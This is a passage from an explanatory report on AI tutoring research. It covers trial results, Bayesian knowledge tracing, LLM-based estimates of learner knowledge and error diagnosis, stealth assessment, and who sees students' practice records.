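Students who practise alone do even less. A study cited by Education Week (2026) found that 40 to 47% of students left to work independently never used the AI platform. The Tennessee students did practise, because the school had set aside the time and a teacher was in the room. *One Click Away* contrasts their half hour a week with voluntary programmes, where median use is often close to zero.

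Assigning particular problems may also help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle-school students. Teachers chose the problems, and half the students solved at least two a week, a high share for school software, although only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Students who solved at least two a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used it less, but they may have been keener on maths to begin with.

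Using learning software more doesn't guarantee more learning. *One Click Away* mentions a trial of a reading platform in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged the children to use the software. The children used it more, but their reading didn't improve.

### Why anyone works without a reward

People sometimes make an effort without facing any consequence, contrary to what the objection assumes. Self-determination theory, discussed earlier in connection with grades, is the main explanation. According to the theory, people put effort into an activity for its own sake when it meets three needs: *autonomy* (the sense of acting by choice), *competence* (the sense of being able to do the activity and getting better at it), and *relatedness* (the sense of being connected to other people who care).

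People can also work willingly at something dull if they see the point of it, so the theory doesn't imply that learners should be left alone. A teacher can require fifteen minutes of fractions and still support autonomy by explaining why the practice matters and letting students choose where to start.

Removing grades takes away one source of pressure, which may help with autonomy, but it does nothing for competence or relatedness. The Tennessee students were in remedial maths because they were behind, and they made mistakes in over half of their exercise sessions. If an AI tutor responds to each mistake with another question, they may take it as more evidence that they can't do maths. The chat also doesn't connect them with anyone who would mind if they left.

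Goblins could talk with students through a cartoon avatar of their own teacher. Jing Liu, who led that study, suspects the avatar is why some hard-to-engage students used Goblins. If so, relatedness may matter more than designers of text chatbots have assumed. But the earlier experiments with cameras suggest that a teacher's presence has drawbacks when students take it as surveillance.

None of these trials measured the three needs, so the theory explains their results only after the fact. It could also be wrong about which need matters most. The simplest rival explanation is that tired thirteen-year-olds avoid asking good questions because it is hard work.

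### Two university trials with opposite results

University courses have grades, deadlines and exams, so students who use a tutor there still face consequences. Two recent trials of AI tools in such courses had conflicting results.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The university wanted evidence before offering its AI assistant to all 40,000 students, so the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses. The assistant ran on GPT-4o. Instructors selected the course materials it drew on and chose whether it answered directly or acted as a tutor.

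In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Homework scores didn't improve. Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for other students.

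Students' participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignment submissions fell by 0.90 SD, a very large drop. This may directly explain some of the fall in grades, if instructors gave marks for work that students stopped doing. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than those who didn't to say they asked their instructor fewer questions.

About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The largest category includes both requests for help with learning and requests for answers, so it is unclear how much students copied. Thirty instructors is also few for a trial that relies on course grades, because instructors grade differently.

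Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that consequences keep students working. Students with the assistant took part much less, even though these courses had the ordinary consequences.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, got the opposite result. Their trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and forecasting, over three terms. The researchers asked each instructor to design an AI tool for their own class and helped them build it. They randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how each class's results had changed from earlier years.

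Students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 SD higher on exams taken without AI, most of which were supervised and on paper. The gain was 0.26 SD when the analysis treated each class as one unit. Both estimates are uncertain, and the student-level gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 SD.

Some tools played a client or manager whom students had to interview, and others coached students through problems or produced practice questions. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could see an answer. Li and colleagues give most of the credit to the instructors, who knew their classes and kept adjusting the tools, whereas earlier trials had imposed one tool on everybody.

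That may be right, but the trial was too small to distinguish between designs. Instructors who build a practice tool may also match it closely to their own exam. That would be good teaching, up to a point, but it could make the gain look broader than it is. Students most often praised the tools for practice and exam preparation.

The tools didn't measurably change attendance, homework completion or other signs of engagement, though these measures don't capture most private study. Even in this trial, the most successful of the group, about half the instructors described uneven voluntary use in interviews. One said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

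### Should learners have to try first?

Experiments that test the question directly have found surprisingly little evidence that learners skip the thinking when they can get help immediately. That concern is reasonable, and it is why many tutors make learners attempt a problem before helping them.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 students study an economics textbook passage for 25 minutes in a Berlin laboratory. One group had only the text, and another could also question an AI tutor throughout. A third had to read alone for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. All then took a supervised test without the text or the AI, and earned €0.25 for each right answer.

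The researchers predicted that reading first would work best, but students who had the tutor throughout beat the text-only group by 0.34 SD, while those who had to read first beat it by an unreliable 0.13 SD. The 0.21 SD gap between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the safest conclusion is that waiting for the tutor didn't help.

Students who had the tutor from the start used it sparingly at first and more over time. Those who got it later sent a burst of long messages as soon as it appeared, which may have interrupted their reading. The gains were concentrated among students who started with less knowledge and among those who said they didn't tend to procrastinate. Free access may therefore help weak students with good study habits more than weak students without them, who are the students the objection is about.

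Reading for ten minutes is also different from attempting a problem. Walker and colleagues found two American studies of university students that, between them, showed no significant benefit from requiring an attempt before AI access or from offering help unasked when students seemed to struggle. In a Spanish study, a system that decided when students could use AI produced better reading scores than unlimited access, but no better than having no AI.

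Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment with 199 American college students. Students who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints, as guarded tutors usually do. The students who got hints felt more encouraged and independent, and reported more mental effort.

The difference from Bastani's result may come from how students got and used the answers. In the American experiment, the answer came as feedback, with an explanation. In Turkey, students could get an answer to every practice problem and move on without reading the explanation. The subjects and ages also differed, so this is a guess, but it suggests that showing a learner the answer may matter less than what the learner has to do next. NUMI's three-in-a-row rule follows this reasoning, since the learner still has to solve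 the next question.

### Comparing the trials

The trials differ in four ways that matter to the objection: whether students had to use the tutor, where it came in their course, whether they had to try first, and whether they later took a test without AI.

| Trial | Required or optional | Place in the course | Attempt first? | What followed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open GPT-4 | Optional help in required practice | Review sessions in class | No | Exam without AI, same session | 17% lower grades |
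| Bastani and colleagues, guarded GPT-4 | Optional help in required practice | Review sessions in class | Not required, but it withheld answers | Exam without AI, same session | No difference |
| *One Click Away* | Practice required, tutor optional | Replaced usual remedial work | Not required, but it withheld answers | School district's maths test each term | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Optional | Added to existing courses | Depended on the instructor | Final course grade | 0.37 SD lower |
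| Li and colleagues | Varied by class | Designed for the course | Yes, in most classes | Mostly supervised exams | 0.32 SD higher |
| Fischer and colleagues | Optional help in a fixed study period | Laboratory, outside any course | No, though one group read first | Supervised test, paid by score | 0.23 SD higher |

The six rows in this table are too few to show which design features led to better results. Li's trial did best, and it built the tutor into the course, required an attempt, and finished with a supervised exam. But the trials also differed in their students, who ranged from remedial maths pupils to graduate students, and in their tools, which ranged from a bare chat window to a simulated client.

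A supervised exam after practice doesn't always stop learners from copying. The two clearest gains came with such an exam, which keeps practice free of judgement while giving learners a reason to take it seriously. But Bastani's students with open GPT-4 also faced an exam without AI shortly after practising, and they still copied. A later exam can deter copying only among learners who realise it will hurt them, and these students hadn't. A short question without help, straight after a worked solution, would show them the harm sooner.

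None of these trials randomly assigned students to the same tutor with and without stakes. Bastani's trial compared tools, Fischer's compared times of access, and the others compared students with and without the AI. So they can't show whether grading the Tennessee students' conversations would have produced more questions, or whether removing the tiny mark from the programming lab would have produced fewer clicks on "See Solution". It remains untested whether higher stakes would make students think harder with AI, as Kentz believes, or less hard.

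The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. Walker and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of the 1,686 papers in the Stanford collection at the end of June 2026, and 42 of those concerned tools for students. Much of the student research took place at universities. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. In one study of 211 American undergraduates, access to AI improved knowledge a week later, and the gains lasted better among students who had used it for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays. Students chose how to use it, so the more diligent may have chosen explanations. No study yet shows whether gains last for months.

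In one study in the review, American teachers received AI summaries of how a class had done on an assignment, including which students needed support. Students became more likely to start and finish their assignments, but their scores didn't rise. Knowing that a teacher will notice, even without a grade, may lead students to do more of the work without doing it better.

### Getting learners to start without grading their answers

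A school can therefore encourage learners to practise without grading their answers. Scheduling time for practice has the best evidence behind it, and teachers can also assign problems and notice who hasn't begun. Credit for effort, the compromise suggested for quizzes, is easier to arrange, but the programming lab shows why it has to reward the attempt, because a mark for finished work can give learners a reason to get the work from somewhere else.

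Requiring conversation is riskier, because students who must send the tutor six messages will send six, whether or not the messages help them learn. It is better for the tutor to start the conversation after a mistake by asking a question that takes a few seconds to answer, as NUMI does. Khan Academy's 2026 redesign of Khanmigo moves in this direction, but it came too late for the Tennessee trial to test.

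When a learner is stuck on 3/4 ÷ 1/2, the tutor could show the full solution after one real try, then immediately give 5/6 ÷ 1/3 without help. A learner who copied the first solution without reading it will get stuck on the second problem, but the explanation will still be on the screen and the attempt won't be graded. Refusing to show the solution would mainly teach the learner to open another chatbot, where nobody follows up. The trials give some support for each part of this approach, but nobody has tested the parts together, and a learner determined to avoid the work can paste the second problem into ChatGPT too.

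## How the tutor estimates what a learner knows

After a learner reads a worked solution to 3/4 ÷ 1/2, the tutor has to choose the next problem. It could set 5/6 ÷ 1/3, go back to what a half is, or move on to percentages. Unless the tutor follows a fixed list, its choice depends on a running estimate of what the learner knows, which researchers call a *learner model*. The tutor has to judge answers to maintain this estimate. Otherwise, it would give the same next problem to someone who misread a division sign and someone who has been lost for two weeks.

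An estimate used only for teaching can be rougher than a mark, because if it leads to a poor choice of problem, the learner's next few answers will usually correct it. A mark has to be fair, because other people will act on it and the learner may not get another chance. A tutor can therefore judge every practice answer, use those judgements to choose problems, and leave marks to a separate test.

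### Four numbers and a wrong answer

The classic method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It treats each skill as something a learner either knows or doesn't. Nobody can observe this directly, so the software stores the probability that the learner knows the skill and revises it after every answer. *pyBKT* (Badrinath, Wang and Pardos, 2021) defines the four parameters the method needs.

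| Parameter | What it means | Fraction example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Chance that the learner knows the skill before the first question | 0.40 |
| Slip | Chance that someone who knows the skill answers wrongly | 0.10 |
| Guess | Chance that someone who doesn't know the skill answers correctly | 0.20 |
| Learning rate | Chance that someone who doesn't know the skill learns it from one question and its feedback | 0.15 |

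Software estimates these values by fitting the model to many students' past answers. The values here are invented but plausible. For factorising polynomials, Badrinath and colleagues estimated a prior of 0.17, a guess rate of 0.26 and a learning rate of 0.13 from the records of ASSISTments, an American maths platform.

Write p for the current estimate, s for slip, g for guess and t for the learning rate. The software first works out p′, the chance that the learner already knew the skill, given the answer:

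After a right answer: p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After a wrong answer: p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill from the question and the feedback:

New estimate = p′ + (1 − p′)t

In an imaginary group of 100 learners, 40 know how to divide fractions, but 4 of them slip and answer wrongly. The other 60 don't know how, and 48 of them answer wrongly. Only 4 of the 52 learners who answer wrongly know the skill, so p′ is about 0.08. Adding 15% of the remaining 0.92 to account for learning brings the new estimate to about 0.22.

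A right answer would have come from 36 learners who know the skill and 12 who guessed, so p′ is 36/48, or 0.75. The learning step then raises it to about 0.79.

The tutor can use these estimates to predict whether the learner will get a similar problem right. The chance is about 35% at an estimate of 0.22 and about 75% at 0.79. At 0.22, the tutor should probably explain more before it asks again.

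The same calculation helps determine whether 3/8 was a slip or a gap in knowledge. Here the chance of a slip is only 8%. But if the learner had already answered three fraction problems correctly, the estimate would have been 0.99 and the chance of a slip 93%, so the same wrong answer would call for a nudge rather than a lesson. Vanacore and colleagues sketch a design in which knowledge tracing estimates these probabilities and the language model acts on them, sending the learner back to earlier material if necessary. They describe such combinations as early-stage and in need of testing.

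### What one mistake costs

Suppose the learner typed 3/8 to see whether multiplying straight across would work. It doesn't, so the tutor explains why, and the learner gets the next three problems right. A classmate gets all four right.

| After question | Wrong once, then right | Right every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.98 | Above 0.99 |
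| Mark, if all four count | 75% | 100% |

By the end the two estimates are nearly the same, so the teaching that follows should be too. If the tutor moves on from a skill once the estimate passes 0.95, the learner answers two extra questions because of the experiment. In a gradebook, the learner would lose a quarter of the marks, even after understanding the point, and a learner who knew that would have good reason not to experiment.

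The estimate also penalizes a late mistake less than NUMI's rule of three right answers in a row does. A mistake after three right answers lowers the estimate only from 0.99 to 0.94.

The estimate is still not a good grade, because it depends on when it is read: the same learner would be at 0.22 after the first question and 0.98 ten minutes later. The next section discusses whether schools should ever count such numbers.

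### Right answers with help

The guess rate of 0.20 is for a learner working alone. If the tutor first gives a strong hint, perhaps by writing out 3/4 × 2/1 and leaving only the multiplication, a learner with no idea why you flip the second fraction might get the answer 60% of the time.

With a hint, 36 of the 40 learners who know the skill give the right answer, and so do 36 of the 60 who don't. A right answer is now equally likely to come from either group, so p′ is 0.50 and the new estimate is about 0.58, compared with 0.79 without a hint. Three hinted right answers in a row raise the estimate to 0.82, only slightly more than one right answer without a hint.

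The model can also overestimate what a learner knows. If the tutor has practically given the answer away, so that the guess rate is 0.90, a right answer carries no information and p′ stays at 0.40. The learning step still raises the estimate to 0.49, because it applies after every question, whether or not the learner read the explanation. No formula can allow for help that the tutor never sees, so an answer copied from another chatbot raises the estimate to the full 0.79.

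Some versions of the method fit separate guess and slip rates to each question, and Ryan Baker and colleagues used the context of an answer to work out whether it was a guess or a slip. More simply, a tutor could record whether each answer followed a hint and ask at least one question without help before it treats a skill as learned.

A more serious weakness is that the standard model assumes nobody forgets. An estimate of 0.98 in June is still 0.98 in September, so the tutor has no reason to return to the skill. Badrinath and colleagues cite a study in which students' answers got worse the longer they went without practice, and a forgetting rate explained this better than a higher slip rate did. Forgetting may also be why NUMI's rule made no difference a week later. *StanBKT* (2026) lists forgetting as a parameter alongside the original four.

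### Estimating from a conversation

Knowledge tracing needs a series of right and wrong answers, which messages like "I don't get why you flip it" don't provide. Language models can interpret such messages, so researchers have tried using these models to estimate what a learner knows as a conversation proceeds.

In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) estimated what students knew from their conversations with a tutor. GPT-4o first read each conversation, marked each student reply as right or wrong, and listed the skills the reply required, using the Common Core, a set of American school standards. The researchers then trained a smaller language model to read a conversation up to a given point, estimate the student's mastery of each skill in the tutor's next question, and average these estimates to get the probability of a correct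 reply.

A score called AUC measures how good the predictions were. It is the percent chance that the software gave a randomly chosen right reply a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

On 153 real conversations with Khanmigo, the language model scored 65.8 and ordinary knowledge tracing scored 52.5. When the language model had to choose between "right" and "wrong", it was correct 58% of the time, the same as always choosing "right". It scored 76.7 on a larger set of conversations in which GPT-3.5 simulated the students. The best methods can pass 80 on ordinary exercises.

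A learner's knowledge is hard to trace through conversation. The Khanmigo conversations had four or five usable replies each, and nothing linked conversations by the same student. Students also answered questions with questions, jumped to the final solution, or asked for another problem.

A tutor's estimates of what a learner knows also partly reflect the difficulty of the question. In one conversation, a student correctly worked out the length of a line, and the model's estimates for the skills in the next question fell. That question was harder, and the student got it wrong, so the forecast was good. But a teacher reading the estimates would have concluded that the student knew less after a right answer than before.

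In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the student's ability, θ, from the difficulty of the tutor's next question, d. Their system estimates a number for each and predicts the chance of a right reply as 1 / [1 + exp(−α(θ − d))], where α sets how steeply the chance changes with the gap. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. This makes the estimate easier to interpret but hardly more accurate, as AUC rose only from 64.9 to 65.3 on real tutoring conversations from the maths platform Eedi.

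The team trained on about 1,600 real conversations, ten times as many as in the Khanmigo set, and the score was about the same. With about 2,200 simulated conversations, the score was 76.6. A shortage of data probably isn't the main problem, then. Real students are harder to predict than a chatbot pretending to be a student. Both teams built on the same small model from 2024, and a current one might do better.

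### Explaining why an answer was wrong

A tutor needs to predict whether a learner's next reply will be right and also to work out what went wrong in earlier ones. Current models have a consistent bias when they diagnose errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) took 100 wrong or incomplete answers from transcripts of online maths lessons with human tutors. Two researchers sorted each answer into one of five kinds of difficulty, such as choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap or a procedural slip, or recorded that there was too little evidence to tell. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then did the same, with the same instructions and 17 worked examples.

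The study measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the labels the two researchers had settled on at only 0.52 to 0.60. A stronger Google model at its maximum reasoning setting did no better, and neither did a majority vote. A second AI's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first AI's diagnosis is correct.

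The two researchers had disagreed on 29 of the 100 cases before discussing them, for a kappa of 0.59, so the models matched the settled labels about as well as the researchers had first matched each other. Unlike the researchers' disagreements, the models' mistakes leaned toward one label. Whatever the true difficulty, when the models got it wrong, they most often called it a conceptual gap. They did this with 61% of the procedural slips, although the set had only six.

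The models also tended to give a diagnosis when there wasn't enough evidence for one. The researchers judged that 21 of the 100 cases couldn't be diagnosed, while each model classified 9 or 10 that way. In one case, the recording cut a student off halfway through a division, after two correct steps, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

In a chat, this bias leads to an explanation the learner didn't need, which wastes a few minutes and may be discouraging. One tutor interviewed by Cohn and colleagues worried that pupils corrected this way would start to think "I'm bad at math". In a school report, the same error would become a line about weak understanding of fractions, even though the pupil might have made only an arithmetic slip. The set was small, deliberately full of hard cases, and drawn from speech without the pupils' written work, so the error rates won't carry over exactly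 to a typed chat.

Cohn and colleagues recommend letting the software's estimates of what a learner knows remain uncertain. Unlike a researcher reading a transcript, a tutor can ask the learner to explain. "How did you get 3/8?" will often bring out reasoning that the tutor could not infer from the answer alone.

Tutors sometimes make mistakes even in simple marking. *EduWild* (2026), which catalogues the failures of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, defines a *missed error* with the example of a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and is told "Exactly right, well done." A *false error* is the opposite, as when a bot rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. Both put a wrong result into the learner model, and the formulas above treat it the same as a correct one.

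### ASSISTments: tutoring that predicts a test

Two lines of research merge tutoring and testing on purpose. The older example is ASSISTments, software for ordinary maths lessons whose name joins "assistance" and "assessment". No Child Left Behind, the American school law of the 2000s, required states to test pupils every year, and critics complained that testing took time away from teaching. In *Addressing The Assessment Challenge In An Online System*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2009) asked whether pupils could learn during the test.

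One system gives pupils practice questions like those in the state exam. When a pupil can't answer one, it immediately tutors them through it and records how much help they needed. These records distinguish a pupil who needed a single hint from one who needed every step, whereas a paper test would mark both wrong.

Feng and colleagues used logs of pupils' interaction with the system to predict scores on the end-of-year state test. A model that used only these interaction records predicted better than a traditional one that used only right and wrong answers. In the project's early data, predictions were systematically too low but had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real scores, which accounts for about half of the variation between pupils. That is accurate enough for a teacher planning next week's lessons, but not to replace the test for a pupil whose predicted score is just below a pass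 mark.

The result fits the arithmetic on hints, since a pupil's need for help is evidence of what they know, and a system that records it can estimate their knowledge better. But this depends on pupils asking for help when they need it. If the prediction replaced the exam, every hint would lower the pupil's score, and a sensible pupil would stop asking and guess instead. The logs would then predict less accurately. Feng and colleagues predicted a test that pupils still had to sit, so their study can't show how much less accurate the predictions would be.

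### Stealth assessment

Valerie Shute coined the term *stealth assessment* in about 2005 for assessment built so deeply into a game or other activity that it doesn't interrupt the learner. Rahimi and Shute (2023) explain in *Stealth assessment* that while someone plays, the software logs what they do, picks out the actions that count as evidence of a skill, and updates its estimate of that skill.

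The hard part is deciding beforehand what counts as evidence. Stealth assessment does this with *evidence-centred design*, a framework by Robert Mislevy and colleagues in which designers write out a competency model (what they want to measure), an evidence model (which actions show it, and how strongly) and a task model (which situations prompt those actions). A fourth model sets how many tasks to give and in what order.

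A fractions tutor could be built the same way. The competency might be understanding that 3/4 ÷ 1/2 is the number of halves that fit into three quarters. The right answer alone would be weak evidence of this, since a learner can get it by flipping the second fraction and multiplying without understanding why. Stronger evidence would be the learner saying, before calculating, that the answer must be more than one, so some tasks would ask for an estimate first.

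Shute's example is *Physics Playground*, a game in which players draw objects, or change settings such as gravity and air resistance, to make a ball hit a balloon. The software combines their actions in a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities that extends the fraction sums to many related skills. It offers help when its estimates of a player's skills are low and sets harder levels when they are high.

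Shute and Rahimi report in *Evidence-Centered Foundations of Stealth Assessment* that these estimates correlated significantly with outside physics tests, both overall and for particular topics. A significant correlation can still be weak, and they don't report the sizes, so it is hard to compare the game with ASSISTments as a predictor. They argue that without the framework the method would be data mining, with patterns that nobody could interpret. That seems a fair warning for language-model tutors, which can produce a confident diagnosis even when nobody has decided what should count as evidence for it.

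Rahimi and Shute say they meant the method for formative use, although others have used it summatively. Researchers have mostly tested whether it measures what it should. Of 27 example studies in their 2023 paper, 20 were at least partly validation studies, four used the estimates summatively, and only one used them to adapt teaching.

Stealth assessment is hidden to keep players absorbed, and a learner who never feels tested has less reason to hide mistakes. But a learner who finds out later may become guarded and could reasonably feel tricked. A tutor can avoid stopping for tests and still tell learners at the start that it uses their answers to choose problems. *Physics Playground* itself has shown players its estimates of what they know on a dashboard.

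### Using the estimate to teach

Even an accurate estimate helps a learner only if the tutor uses it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded 88 studies of conversational AI tutoring. Only 20 of the tutors kept an explicit estimate of the learner, and 14 used it to choose what to do next. Nine studies had such a tutor follow an explicit teaching strategy and also measured a result, such as learning or success on a task.

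A language model may not adapt its tutoring well even when it is given information about the learner. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, varied the information in the prompt across 75 real tutoring situations and checked whether the models' advice changed to suit. Even the best model only marginally matched the adaptivity of an older tutoring system. The study used Llama 3 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, so the test would need to be repeated to judge current tutors.

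*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a trial in Taipei that tested having a separate algorithm, rather than the chatbot, choose each student's next problem. The researchers worked with the city government on a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made a real effort. The researchers randomly gave half the students a fixed list of problems, from easy to hard, and the other half problems that the algorithm chose one at a time.

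Ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed here because students' code rarely runs on the first try, often because of a missing bracket. The software would have recorded a long run of wrong answers and estimated that students were learning nothing. The algorithm instead estimated each student's starting level, the highest level they could reach, and how fast they were improving. A language model supplied the evidence by counting serious attempts at each problem, excluding changes in spacing, and by rating how productively the student had used the chatbot. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the most promising, and set its first problem at one of four levels of difficulty. It repeated this process after each answer.

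| Group | Gain on the written exam from chosen problems (SD) |
|---|---|
| All 770 students analysed | 0.15 |
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 |
| Students with some experience | 0.008 |
| Students at less selective schools | 0.173 |
| Students at more selective schools | 0.039 |

Students sat the exam in person, on paper and without devices. The overall gain is respectable for a change that added no lessons and no work for teachers, but the margin of error runs from about 0.02 to 0.28. The analysis excluded some of the 1,047 students who started the course, including those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating. Losses did not differ significantly between the two groups.

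Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling. But Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate", so it is better left out of descriptions of the gain.

The reason the chosen problems helped is less clear. Both groups completed about the same number, but students with chosen problems spent about three minutes longer on each, and the extra time and attempts could statistically account for the whole gain. Their problems were also harder on average. The researchers doubt that difficulty alone explains the result, but their evidence comes from a pilot with 28 students, too few to rule it out. The trial also didn't include a simpler adaptive rule, such as moving up a level after each quick success, so it doesn't show that reading the chats justified the extra effort.

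The course's separation of evaluation from certification is easier to copy than its algorithm. Software evaluated every submission and conversation, but students could resubmit as often as they liked without penalty, and the estimates only set the difficulty of the next problem. To earn the certificate, which they could use in college applications, students had to finish the homework and pass the written exam.

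These students had volunteered for an optional course, many had highly educated parents, and the certificate gave them a reason to continue. It is unknown whether the same algorithm would keep a student engaged who is behind and doesn't want to be there. Ken Koedinger, one of the researchers behind ASSISTments, told The Hechinger Report that he is trying another use for such estimates, in which AI models alert a remote human tutor when a struggling student starts to lose focus. He said this approach was having more success. It also means that someone outside the chat learns that the student is struggling.

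## Who sees the practice record, and whether it may be graded

When the learner sends "I don't get why you flip it", the message goes to the company that runs the tutor. The company usually saves it and passes it to a language model, often one that belongs to a different company. By the time the learner has read the reply, software may also have turned the exchange into a mark, an estimate and a line in a report for the teacher.

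*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes MRDash, a prototype dashboard for university teachers whose students get help from an AI tutor. A filter removes sensitive information from each message before it goes into a database. When the session ends, another AI reads the conversation and writes a report. The design puts that report on the website where the teacher already runs the course.

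Practice can become assessment at any stop on a route like this, including several where nobody gives a grade.

| Stop | What happens to the exchange | How it could become assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Software marks 3/8 wrong | The mark lowers a homework score |
| Storage | The company saves the chat under the learner's name | Someone looks it up a year later |
| Interpretation | An AI names the difficulty, or rates the learner | A guess starts to pass for a finding |
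| Dashboard | The teacher reads the rating | It colours the end-of-year report |
| Course website | Practice scores copy across to the gradebook | They count, perhaps because nobody changed a setting |
| Handover | The school passes the file to next year's teacher | Someone who never saw the chat picks the learner's maths group |

The dashboard's effect on grading is harder to notice than a copied score. A teacher who has seen "weak on fractions" beside a pupil's name since October can't easily forget it in June, even if the school has a rule against grading practice.

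*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), which surveys research on young people's safety with AI, warns that educational AI may create an institutional record that stays with a child. It treats privacy as something people manage by deciding who gets access to them and when. On that view, a school that calls a tutor "private" still has to work out who gets which piece of information, and why.

### What learners would share

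Learners object to some parts of the record more than others. For *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 pupils at three public secondary schools in China what an AI maths tutor could use to help them, and let them tick as many answers as they liked.

| Information the tutor could use | Pupils willing |
|---|---|
| The steps they take to solve a problem | 74.5% |
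| The kinds of mistake they often make | 73.0% |
| How long they stay stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

Pupils seem to distinguish between information about the problem and information about themselves. They also saw less use for the attention data: 73.7% wanted help when they got stuck partway through a problem, but only 23.0% wanted it when they were distracted. Pupils most often said they regain focus by taking a break, which a tutor that tracked attention might record as a lapse.

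The survey asked what the tutor could use, but not who else could see it. A pupil may be happy for software to use a mistake to choose the next problem but unhappy for a teacher to read about that mistake. Teachers also passed on the survey invitations, and pupils were answering about an imagined tutor. The 74.5% is therefore weak evidence that pupils would accept a teacher's dashboard.

The eight students who tried MRDash were generally comfortable with teachers seeing a summary of their difficulties, but one wanted to withhold "the specific conversation content or how many questions I asked", in case the teacher thought they had asked too many. MRDash shows teachers the number of messages in each session, which comes close to what that student wanted to hide. Another student wanted wrong hypotheses to stay private, but a wrong hypothesis, such as the belief that division always makes numbers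 smaller, is often what a teacher most needs to know.

### What the teacher could see

Schools and developers have several designs to choose from, and can combine them.

| The teacher sees | Gain | Loss | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chat | The learner's own words | Hours of reading | Learners ask less |
| A summary of each session | A quick picture of each learner | The evidence behind it | The summary is wrong and nobody notices |
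| Class totals | Which topic to reteach | Who is stuck | One lost pupil vanishes into a good average |
| Excerpts the learner sends | A question the learner wants answered | Everything else | Those who most need help send nothing |
| Test results, with practice in a separate store | A result that owes nothing to hints | Evidence of how the learner got there | Someone joins the two stores later |
| Recent records only | Enough to plan next week | The longer history | A label outlasts the chat behind it |

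The company Colleague AI gives teachers full access to pupils' chats with its tutor, according to Esbenshade's *Research & Development Update*, but few teachers could read them all. The programming class whose chats Ma and colleagues loaded into MRDash had 22 students and 230 sessions. Reading those sessions at three minutes each would take eleven and a half hours. A busy teacher will read only some chats, and may well choose those of pupils they already distrust, who then get caught for things that others also do.

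Teachers may not want to read every chat. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, interviewed 27 American middle-school teachers in groups after they had built their own classroom chatbots. Those who discussed dashboards wanted alerts and summaries, with the option of opening a chat when something looked wrong. One warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times".

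MRDash withholds the entire transcript. Its summaries describe what the student seemed to want, where they got stuck and how the session developed. They also count requests by type and list risks, such as relying on direct answers. Six university instructors and eight students explored it for about half an hour during a workshop. On five-point scales, the instructors rated it 4.67 for saving time, 4.5 for usefulness and 4.0 for trustworthiness. The students rated their comfort with what it shared at 4.25.

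The trust rating is hard to interpret because the instructors couldn't see the chats, so they couldn't check the summaries. One of them asked for a way to inspect the details for at-risk students. The students were looking at chats from a 2024 course under pseudonyms, which is very different from watching their own teacher read about their own confusion. Ma and colleagues say they didn't observe real use over time, including whether it discourages students from asking questions.

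Colleague AI's teachers could compare the summaries with the chats. Over seven weeks, 20 of them reviewed more than 140 summaries and found about two-thirds fully accurate. Only four summaries had several problems on more than one of the five qualities the teachers judged. Problems were common with very short or frustrated messages and with judgements of how engaged a pupil was. Since a confused pupil is likely to send short, frustrated messages, the summaries may be least reliable for the pupils a teacher most wants to find. These figures come from the company that sells the product, so an outside check would be useful.

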